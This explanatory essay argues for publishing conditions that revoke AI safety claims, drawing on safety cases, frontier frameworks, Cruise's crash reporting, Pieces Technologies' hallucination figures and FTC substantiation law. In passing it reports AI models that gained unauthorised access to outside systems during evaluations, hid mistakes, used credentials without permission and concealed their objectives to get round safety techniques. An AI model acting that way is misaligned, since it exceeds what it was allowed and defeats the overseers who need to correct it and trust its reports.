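# Tying public AI safety claims to conditions that revoke them

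## What it means to bind a safety claim to a condition

A safety claim is a public statement that an AI system, or the way a company builds and runs it, meets some standard of safety, accuracy or control. Developers, who build the models, and deployers, who use a model or sell a service based on it, make these claims based on the evidence they have at the time. The claim then stays on a website or in a contract while the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside inspection of the leading AI companies, warns that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks".

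One possible remedy is for the company to publish, along with the claim, the conditions that would end it. If those conditions are met, the claim comes down by rule, even if the company would by then prefer to keep it up.

### Where the claims appear, and three kinds of them

The most detailed claims appear in system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Broader claims appear in safety frameworks, the company-wide policies described below. Developers also make claims to ordinary customers in advertisements and on product pages, and governments sometimes sue over these. Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT and failed to protect children, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

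AI companies also make safety claims to investors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing the same month. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic also made a safety claim when it said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Executives also speak to legislators, under oath at some hearings and less formally elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met US lawmakers in July 2026 to discuss new models and a security breach (The American Bazaar, *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident*, 2026).

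It helps to sort all these statements by what would count as their failing.

A behaviour claim describes what a system does or cannot do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give the general form "the model cannot perform X harmful capability". For example, Anthropic (2026) stated in February, in the public log of changes to its safety policy, that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It also wrote that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A behaviour claim can become false without any misconduct by the company making the claim, because users find a new way of prompting the model or a supplier changes it. Lee and colleagues point out that many deployers build on other companies' models, whose owners may update them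 without notice, so a deployer's test results may no longer describe the system it runs.

Claims about a company's process describe what its people do, such as running a test at set intervals, keeping logs, or sending a report to outside reviewers. Outsiders can verify these claims if they can see the company's records, but a process claim can be true even when the system is dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

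Promises concern the future, and they often appear alongside other kinds of statement. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons misuse. The same table cell also contains an expectation, that the company will keep meeting the criteria it recommends to the whole industry, and a disclaimer, that it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who adapt. A hurried reader could take all three as promises. Unlike a measurement, a promise can also fail because the company rewrites it. This policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Anthropic describes the targets in its companion safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which it will grade itself.

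### Safety cases and safety frameworks

In engineering, a safety claim with its reasoning written out is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. Its author states objectives (how safe the system must be), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. Someone else reviews the case, and then a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The system is assumed to be unsafe at the start, and to overturn that assumption the author must explain why the test results add up to safety, not just list the tests passed. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies adopted the method after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s cast doubt on simple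 rule-following, and it is now common in aviation and nuclear power. In the paper's illustrative case for an AI model, risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause such harm. The scope includes a margin for later improvement, such as a year's expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and the developer must prepare a new case once the system outgrows that margin. The method is immature for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, conceded that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for one.

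A safety framework covers a whole company and all its frontier models. The developer publishes how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at given thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the evaluation organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, compares the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025. Typically the developer names capabilities that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, schedules tests for them, and lists the security and safeguards it will have in place before releasing a model with those capabilities. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a deployment, eight include conditions for halting development, and all include provisions for their own revision. Some companies now keep a separate framework to comply with the law. On its page of voluntary commitments,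 Anthropic distinguishes the framework it maintains to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary.

The halting conditions look much like the conditions a revocable claim needs, but they govern only the developer's conduct. A developer whose model crosses a threshold has to add safeguards or stop. It doesn't have to withdraw anything it has already told the public about that model.

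### Revocation, and what it is not

A revocation condition is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that causes a claim to lose its standing. A claim has standing when the company may present it as current and others, such as an insurer or a hospital's purchasing department, may rely on it. Revocation is the loss of that standing under a rule set in advance, whether or not the company agrees at the time. Retraction is the company's public act of withdrawing the claim and telling those who relied on it. Either can happen without the other. An auditor might remove a claim from a public register while the company's sales staff keep repeating it, and a cautious company might retract a claim when no revocation condition has been met.

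A correction differs from a revocation because the company that made the claim decides whether it was wrong and when to change it. IBTimes' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) reports that OpenAI set up a formal process in September 2026 for investigating and publicly reporting model behaviour that it considers unexpected or concerning. That is more than many companies do, but OpenAI still judges what is concerning, and a report of misbehaviour does not by itself withdraw anything the company said before.

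A product recall acts on the product, whereas revoking a safety claim removes only the claim, and the product can stay on sale. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes something closer to a recall, with certificates whose loss would end a system's right to operate. The grounds for revoking a certificate are a material incident, evidence that proves inaccurate or incomplete, a change to the system beyond its approved scope, and new thresholds from a regulator. The same grounds would work for a safety claim, and a false alarm would then do less harm, because the company would lose a marketing statement rather than its business.

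A fine punishes a past violation, which an authority must first establish. That can take years, and paying the fine does not in itself take the statement down. Revocation needs no finding of fault, because an honest and careful company can make a claim that later stops being true.

The current AI proposal closest to revocation comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to be "automatically deprecated when key underlying assumptions no longer hold". A revocable safety claim would extend this rule from auditors' findings to the company's own public statements.

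### The four parts of a revocable claim

Suppose, to invent a case, that a company sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge summaries. Its claim might have these parts:

- Statement: at most 2% of the tool's summaries leave out a medicine that the patient is taking.
- Condition: in a random sample of 1,000 summaries from any one month, more than 30 leave out a medicine.
- Check: an outside firm of pharmacists draws the sample, reads it and publishes the count every month.
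- Consequence: within five working days of a failed audit, the company removes the statement from its website and sales material and writes to every hospital that bought the tool.

The threshold is 30 failures, rather than the 20 expected at a 2% failure rate, because samples vary. A tool that truly fails 2% of the time would exceed 20 failures by chance in over four months out of ten, but would exceed 30 in only about one month in eighty. The drawback is that a tool that fails 2.5% of the time would pass most audits even though it breaks its claim.

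Existing statements tend to have only some of these parts. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch has a statement (risk below a stated number), a condition (the system outgrows its margin) and something like a consequence (the developer prepares a new case). The sketch was only an illustration, but it does not specify who measures the growth or whether the old claim stands while the developer prepares the new case. Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4.6 rests on a published threshold, but Anthropic itself decided that the model had not crossed it.

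### The argument in five premises

The case for revocable safety claims rests on five premises:

1. The claim could turn out false.
2. What would undermine the claim's support can be named beforehand.
3. Someone other than the claimant can observe whether it has happened.
4. Withdrawal then follows without the claimant's fresh consent, and reaches those who relied on the claim.
5. Companies will still say something informative on these terms.

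If all five hold for a claim, tying it to a condition is feasible and worth the trouble, but each of the five is open to doubt.

Many safety statements could never be proven false. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, calls the company's corporate structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. It is hard to think of a measurement that would contradict that. When a claim is specific enough to be proven false, advertising law already requires the company to have evidence before making it. A revocation rule would also specify what happens when that evidence no longer supports the claim.

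It is harder to specify in advance what would invalidate a safety claim for an AI model than for a railway signal. Engineers build a signal to a specification and can list the ways it might depart from it, whereas Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot now "give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason that would make an argument's conclusion false or its evidence inadequate. They have methods for finding defeaters, but a list made in advance will still omit the ones nobody thought of.

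Outside observation is limited. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing models by their behaviour, calls a safety claim fragile when an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or when the structure of the evidence does not support the inference to the claim. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside review of the company's rewritten policy, welcomes its new public risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The company making a claim may also be becoming less able to check it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its ability to measure how well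 aligned its models are "may decline", because the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

Withdrawing a claim without consent requires someone with the power to do it, and the people who rely on the claim have to find out. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes publishing each revocation in cryptographically verifiable logs, so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status. That would probably work for institutions with software to query a log, but a parent who read a reassuring product page two years ago won't check one.

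A revocation rule would also affect what companies choose to say. By Nolan's count, risk factors take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing, and a company never has to withdraw a warning for being too pessimistic. GovAI thought it better on balance for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Under a revocation rule, every company would face a similar choice each time it drafted a sentence. It could make a specific claim that might be revoked, such as "at most 2%", or a vague one, such as "designed with accuracy in mind".

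## Which safety claims are precise enough to fail

American courts would probably treat "designed with accuracy in mind" as puffery, meaning praise too vague to test, rather than as a statement of fact. A hospital that bought software because of that phrase would have little to sue over, since no event could show the phrase to be false. "At most 2% of summaries leave out a medicine" is a factual claim. The same word can be puffery or part of a factual claim, depending on what a reasonable listener would take it to mean. "Safe" in a slogan is usually puffery, but "safe for children under three" on a toy's box probably isn't.

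Puffery therefore can't have a revocation condition, but plenty of factual claims are also too loose to test. "The model cannot help with cyberattacks" is either true or false, yet two honest testers could disagree about it indefinitely, having tried different attacks on different versions. To make a claim testable, the company has to fix seven things:

- System version: which model, with which instructions and filters around it.
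- Use: for example, drafting summaries that a doctor will check, as opposed to sending them straight to patients.
- Population of cases: which patients, languages or roads the claim covers.
- Measure: what counts as a failure, and who decides the borderline cases.
- Threshold: how many failures are too many.
- Test effort: how many cases the testers tried, and how hard they tried to make the system fail.
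- Date: when the testing ended.

Test effort matters most when a company says its model cannot do something, because three months of failed attempts by specialists are much stronger evidence than an afternoon of failed attempts. Even the invented discharge-summary claim ("at most 2%") omits some items on this list. It specifies the measure, the threshold and the monthly sample, but not the software version or the kind of patient, so the vendor could meet it by selling mainly to wards with short, simple stays.

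### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

A lawsuit over robotaxis shows how much the wording matters. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), began a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2021. GM's investors later sued both companies in *Shamoon v. General Motors*, alleging that executives had misrepresented the technology. In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar, of the federal district court in eastern Michigan, decided which of the investors' claims could proceed, in an opinion that FindLaw published as *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to fraud, so the ruling did not establish that anything the executives said was false.

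Cruise's executives had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The investors thought both descriptions were false because Cruise's staff kept helping the cars remotely. They alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles.

The judge assessed "fully driverless" by what a reasonable investor would have understood at the time. GM's chief executive had explained that the service would "take the driver out of the vehicle", and Cruise's own safety report discussed its remote operators. The judge treated the phrase as a factual claim rather than puffery, but held that in this context it meant only that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true.

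"Level 4" comes from an engineering standard for driving automation. A Level 4 system must do all of the driving within the conditions it is designed for, and when it can't continue reliably, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors could check the cars against both requirements. They alleged that remote operators took over the driving 2–4% of the time, telling cars to reverse or make U-turns, and that cars stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and had to wait for staff to fetch them. The judge held that if these allegations were true, the cars plausibly failed both requirements. Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review of the year's cases, discusses the ruling under the heading "When Technical Jargon Cuts Against You".

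A precise false statement is securities fraud only if the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, had told investors that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop". The judge thought this was plausibly false but dismissed the claim because the investors had not shown that Ammann knew enough about the remote operators. The "Level 4" claims survived only against Cruise itself and two executives who allegedly received monthly reports on remote interventions, its later chief executive Kyle Vogt and its chief operating officer. A revocation rule would depend on whether the cars met the standard, regardless of what the executives knew.

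The investors also lost on "safer than a human driver", although the claim sounds measurable. They had alleged nothing about how often human drivers make the same mistakes, so the judge had nothing to compare. The executives also hadn't specified which drivers, roads or crashes they meant. Such details matter for another number in the case. When Cruise recalled its cars in November 2023, it estimated that the defect could cause a serious collision once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The opinion repeats a conversion of that rate into 82 to 820 collisions a day. That conversion assumes about 8.2 billion miles of driving a day, roughly the total for the whole United States, but Cruise had only 950 cars.

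In February 2026 the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers because they had not made the statements still at issue, according to GM's lawyers in Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026). By June the investors were still asking for permission to sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. The court had still not decided whether Cruise's cars were Level 4, more than two and a half years after Cruise took them off the road.

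### How Cruise's account of the crash came apart

Regulators acted much faster on a different statement. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated for the company and concluded, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, that the staff did not know the car had dragged the pedestrian when they wrote this. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted about the dragging on an internal channel, and more than 100 employees had heard about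 it before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise still kept giving reporters the incomplete account. The staff believed the statement when they wrote it, but the company had evidence against it within about three and a half hours and had no rule that forced anyone to retract it.

Cruise and the California DMV disagree about what the regulator saw. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that Cruise showed the department on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the rest. The department heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full footage ten days later. Cruise's employees told investigators at Quinn Emanuel that they had played the whole video, or tried to, over a bad internet connection. A forensic check could not determine which video the department was shown. The investigators found that Cruise's staff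 had decided to let the "video speak for itself" when they should have described the dragging aloud, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits. California's rules already listed the grounds for suspension, which include a finding that the vehicles are not safe for public use and a misrepresentation about their safety. That let the department act 22 days after the crash, without having to prove what any executive had intended. But the department had power only over the permits, so its order stopped Cruise from operating without requiring it to withdraw anything it had told the public.

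The written reporting requirement exposed an omission that had gone unnoticed in the meetings. Federal rules required Cruise to file a report within a day describing events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. Its ten-day report left it out too, although Cruise had by then given the federal regulator the full video. In November 2024 Cruise accepted a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This fits poorly with the milder conclusion Quinn Emanuel had reached ten months earlier, after interviewing 88 of Cruise's current and former staff and contractors but none of the regulators.

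### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination rate"

Unlike Cruise's executives, who borrowed a term with a published definition, Pieces Technologies advertised a measure of its own. The Dallas company's software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced a million summaries for more than 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. (A hallucination is something the model has made up.) The company said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* reports that its later marketing gave a severe hallucination rate of "<1 per 100,000", which is a hundred times lower. The August announcement did not define "severe", so a hospital comparing the two figures could not tell whether the software had improved or the company had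 changed what it counted.

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated Pieces Technologies and concluded that its metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have misled hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. They settled in September 2024 without a fine. Under the settlement, when Pieces advertises such a metric, it must either explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising in line with the auditor's findings.

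Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It added that the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can end it after one. No court ruled on whether the rate was accurate. The settlement makes Pieces' future claims easier to test because it covers the metric and how it is calculated, but it sets no error rate at which a claim must be withdrawn.

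### How many clean cases a low rate needs

It takes a great deal of checking to support a rate as low as 1 in 100,000. Suppose the true rate of severe errors is *p* and reviewers check *n* summaries whose errors are independent of each other. The chance that they find no severe errors at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the company needs enough clean summaries to bring that chance down to 5%:

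(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After *n* cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. If the reviewers find one severe error, the company needs about 474,000 summaries. At five minutes a summary, reading 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of one person's full-time work.

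Pieces had enough summaries. Fierce Healthcare reports that it had generated more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement. But a summary counts as a test only if someone checks it, and the summaries are not all independent. The first million covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each, and an error in Monday's summary may well reappear in Tuesday's. In the worst case, that million would count as only 72,000 trials, and even a perfect record would show only that the rate was below about 4 in 100,000. Reviewers also miss errors, and if they catch half of the severe ones, the company needs twice as many summaries.

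The definition of "severe" can matter more than any of this. Reviewers might, for example, read 300,000 summaries and find twelve made-up statements that could have harmed a patient. If the company's definition excludes all twelve, the count is zero and the data support the claim. If three count as severe, the estimate is exactly 1 in 100,000, with an upper bound of 2.6 in 100,000, and the data neither prove nor refute the claim. If all twelve count, the estimate is 4 in 100,000 and the claim is almost certainly false. Hospitals have had no settled scale for severity. Bednarczyk (2026) notes in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* that structured ways of judging the risk from AI-written summaries are still limited, and adapts a method that engineers use to rank failures by their consequences. A company that wants others to be able to check its rate should therefore publish its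 definition, with worked examples, before anyone counts the errors.

### Scoring the frontier developers' frameworks

The companies building the most capable models make far vaguer commitments than Pieces did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. All 780 scores are published with quotations and reasoning so that others can check them.

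The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the youth of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Most of these frameworks contain halting conditions, but an outsider can't show that a company broke a promise to consider halting. The paper concludes that the commitments are often too vague to determine "whether commitments have been kept". For example, outsiders and OpenAI disagreed over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

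The percentages are scores for documents, so a company could score badly and still run careful tests, or score well and ignore its own policy. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment. They based the criteria on a risk-management scheme that one of them had helped to propose, and companies that disagree with the scheme will dispute their scores. The scores also date from December 2025, and Anthropic, for one, has revised its policy since. The finding about vague language is more reliable than any single score, because anyone can read the quoted sentences and ask what would count as breaking them.

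### When precision misleads

A company told to make only testable claims may claim whatever is easiest to measure, and readers may take the narrow claim for a broad one. Cruise's case gives some support to this worry. "Level 4" describes who does the driving and gives little information about how well. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over, which is the sort of thing a Level 4 car is supposed to do when it can't carry on. A fleet could satisfy the standard's basic requirements and still hurt people. Similarly, a rate of made-up statements would not normally count a medicine that the summary leaves out, and a vendor could lower the rate by making its summaries shorter.

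A defined measure can miss important errors, but the gap is easier to notice than in a vague claim. A hospital told an AI tool's hallucination rate still doesn't know how often the tool leaves out medicines, and neither does a hospital told that the tool is "highly accurate." But a pharmacist can read the definition of the hallucination rate and ask about omissions.

A narrow figure is most likely to mislead when a company prints it under a broad headline. A hallucination figure beneath the words "safe for patients" makes that claim seem better supported than it is. Judge Kumar read "fully driverless" in the context of everything else the companies had said, and anyone checking a safety claim should read its headline the same way. If the headline claims more than the company measured, the company should either test the rest or narrow the headline.

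Companies can also publish measures in pairs, chosen so that cheating on one shows up in the other. Pieces could report omissions next to hallucinations, since shorter summaries would tend to have more omissions and fewer hallucinations. A robotaxi firm could report injuries per mile next to remote interventions per mile. Pairs don't help with dangers that nobody has thought to measure, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on committing to look for those. A company can at least list what it has not tested. That list may be more useful than the error rate to a hospital deciding whether to have its own pharmacists read the summaries.

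## Substantiation: the evidence needed before a claim is made

American law requires a company to have evidence for a claim before publishing it, if the claim is specific enough to test. This duty comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) explained that it looks for statements or omissions likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that could affect what they buy, and that it presumes safety could. It also reads an advertisement as the intended audience would, so an exaggeration that doctors would see through can still be deceptive in an advertisement aimed at children.

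### Why a true claim can be unlawful

Before 1970 the FTC had to prove that an advertisement was false. That April it announced a case against the drug company Pfizer over Un-Burn, a lotion that Pfizer said would numb the nerves in sunburnt skin. According to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021), the complaint alleged that the advertisements falsely implied that well-controlled scientific studies supported Pfizer's claims about the lotion, but it did not dispute the claims themselves. In its 1972 decision the Commission did not adopt that theory, but ruled more broadly that an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim when it makes the claim. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, quotes the Commission's warning that a claim without such a basis breaks the law whether or not it is true.

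This applies even to a company whose claim turns out to be right, because every factual claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it. Suppose the vendor of the discharge-summary tool made up its 2% figure, and a later audit found a true rate of 1.8%. The vendor would still have misled hospitals into thinking it had evidence for the figure. Sellers are also better placed than customers to do the checking. In a speech on the doctrine, Pahl (2017) cited the argument that a seller can gather the evidence once for all its customers, whereas each customer would have to repeat the work for every purchase.

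*Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?* (Shaheen, Mudge and Russell, 2010) reprints the Pfizer decision. Pfizer had never tested on people whether its Un-Burn lotion relieved pain. It had injected the lotion into guinea pigs, reviewed the medical literature on the two active ingredients, and checked that rival brands made similar claims. The Commission gave the rivals' claims no weight. It also asked whether evidence about each ingredient could support a claim about the mixture. A deployer that relies on a developer's tests has a similar problem, because its product adds instructions, filters and users that those tests didn't cover.

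The Commission still dismissed the case against Pfizer, because the FTC's lawyers had not shown that the company's reliance on published research was unreasonable. The lawyers had insisted on controlled studies, whereas the Commission thought that published research might be enough for some claims. It remarked that a written report, made in good faith before the product went on sale and clear about the evidence for each claim, would have done much to show a reasonable basis. A safety case could serve as such a report for an AI system.

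### How much evidence is enough

The FTC (1984) restated the rule in a policy statement on substantiation. If an advertisement mentions its evidence, the company must have at least that evidence, so a company that says "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. In FTC's *In the Matter of Bristol-Myers Company, et al* (1983), the Commission ordered the maker of Bufferin and Excedrin to stop calling its painkillers "proven" safer or more effective than others unless two well-controlled clinical tests supported this. The company needed only a reasonable basis to claim freedom from side effects.

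A developer that writes "our evaluations show that the model cannot help build a weapon" is making a "tests prove" claim, which an afternoon of prompting wouldn't support. It is less certain that the FTC could act on such a claim in a system card read mainly by researchers, because it would have to be likely to affect a customer's decision.

When an advertisement doesn't mention any evidence, the FTC uses six factors to decide how much the company needs. Here they are, applied to the claim "our chatbot is safe for teenagers":

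| Factor | How it applies | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A factual claim about safety, with no limit on the kind of use or the degree of safety | More |
| Product | Software that holds long private conversations with minors, and that changes with each update | More |
| Consequences if the claim is false | The chatbot might encourage a teenager to self-harm, and parents who trust the claim might supervise less | More |
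| Benefits if the claim is true | Parents can choose a safer product, and companies can win customers by building one | Less |
| Cost of the evidence | Scripted test conversations are cheap, but following real teenagers for months is expensive | Less |
| What experts consider reasonable | Psychologists and engineers have no agreed test | Unclear |

The first three factors point to a high standard. In a later statement on homeopathic remedies, the FTC (2016) said it generally requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health or safety. This means studies that qualified people conduct objectively, using methods their profession accepts. For claims that a product treats a disease, it has usually meant human clinical trials.

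A comparable study of a chatbot would have to be very large. Suppose the company defines "safe" as seriously harming fewer than 1 in 10,000 teenage users a year. By the 3/*n* rule, it would have to follow about 30,000 teenagers for a year and find no such harm. Some teenagers would come to harm even without using a chatbot, so the company would also need a comparison group, and probably many more participants, to separate out the harm the chatbot caused. The company might well have replaced the model before the study ended.

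Beales, Muris and Pitofsky (2012), in *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors*, explain that the FTC is weighing two possible mistakes, allowing a false claim and prohibiting a true one. The FTC doesn't use a formula, but the trade-off is easy to write down. Let *L* be the harm from allowing the claim if it is false, *B* the benefit lost by prohibiting it if it is true, and *q* the probability that it is true given the evidence. Allowing the claim does more good than harm on average when

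*qB* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently *q* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

If a false claim would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good, the company should be at least 90% sure of the claim before making it. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, it should be at least 99% sure. When no company will pay for the study that would take it from 90% to 99%, a strict standard keeps the claim off the market even if it is true. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* makes a similar objection to the FTC's stricter demands, arguing that they go far beyond what is needed to stop false advertising.

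That objection is stronger for foods and vitamins than for this chatbot. The company could replace "safe for teenagers" with a fact it can afford to support, such as how often the chatbot gave a crisis line's number in 5,000 test conversations written by child psychologists. Keeping the slogan and adding a disclaimer that the chatbot wasn't tested on teenagers probably wouldn't work, because the disclaimer would contradict the slogan. The FTC allows companies to sell a homeopathic remedy for an unproven use if they make clear that no scientific evidence shows it works, but it doubts that many such disclosures would succeed, for the same reason.

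Disagreement among experts tends to help the advertiser. When the FTC accused the supplement maker Lane Labs of making claims without the evidence required by an earlier order, the agency's experts criticised the company's studies for using rats and having too few participants. A federal judge ruled for the company in 2009 because credible experts had supported it, although an appeals court later sent the case back for a closer look at each claim. Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* reports that in a 2015 case over Bayer's probiotic supplement, the government also failed to persuade a court that the claims needed randomised trials. An AI company with a respectable expert and a modest set of tests might therefore be hard to beat in court.

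After losing to Lane Labs in 2009, the FTC began to specify the required evidence in advance. As Shaheen and colleagues describe, its 2010 settlements with Nestlé and the supplement maker Iovate required at least two controlled human trials for certain claims. Each trial had to use the advertised product or an "essentially equivalent" one, with the same active ingredients in the same form and dose. A company could no longer argue afterwards that weaker evidence was good enough. The requirement covered only a few kinds of claim by companies that had settled with the FTC, but AI developers could use the same method for safety claims by stating beforehand which tests support a claim and which changes to the model are large enough to require repeating them.

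### When the evidence goes out of date

Suppose a company tests its chatbot in January and advertises it as safe in February. In June it installs a new model, and in September it is still running the same advertisement. If the January tests were adequate, the company had a reasonable basis for the claim in February, and later events don't change that.

The FTC's rules on later evidence deal with the opposite problem, in which a company advertises first and finds its proof afterwards. The FTC may, at its discretion, consider that proof when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, and how broad an order to impose. The proof does not excuse the company for having advertised without a basis. These limits on later evidence apply only when the FTC charges that a claim lacked support. If it alleges that the claim is false, it can use evidence from any date. So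 if the June model turns out to be dangerous, the FTC can challenge the September advertisement as false.

The case is harder if nobody has tested the June model. The claim may still be true, but the evidence for it concerns a product that the company no longer sells. A new advertisement in September would clearly need current evidence. Whether the old one does may depend on when the company must have its evidence. In 1976 an FTC official told advertisers that they must have it at the time of an advertisement's "first dissemination", according to a paper in FTC's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984). On that reading, the company could leave a web page up indefinitely. But in the Pfizer decision the Commission objected that neither buyer nor seller had a reasonable basis for the claim "at the time of sale". That timing fits a web page better, because the page keeps attracting new customers.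 A company that still uses an old claim to sell its product should probably assume that it needs current evidence.

Even the stricter reading would do little for someone who bought the product in March. The substantiation rule doesn't require the company to tell existing customers that its evidence has expired. The FTC can sometimes order corrective advertising, but only after it has brought a case.

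European law differs from American law on when a trader must produce evidence. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a court or regulator can, where appropriate, require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. The UK's advertising code is closer to the American rule because it requires documentary evidence before publication. The EU's approach may be better suited to claims that can go out of date, because a regulator that asked in September for proof that the chatbot was safe would have little reason to accept tests of the model the company retired in June.

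### Duties to correct and to update

Investors are somewhat better protected than customers when a statement goes out of date. Many American courts recognise a duty to correct, which applies when a company discovers that a statement it made to investors was wrong when it was made. They disagree about whether there is also a duty to update a statement that was accurate when made but has become misleading because of later events. Suppose a listed developer tells investors that none of its models has ever tried to evade oversight. If its staff then find old logs showing that one had, the company must correct the statement. If instead a new model tries to evade oversight a month later, only the disputed duty to update would apply.

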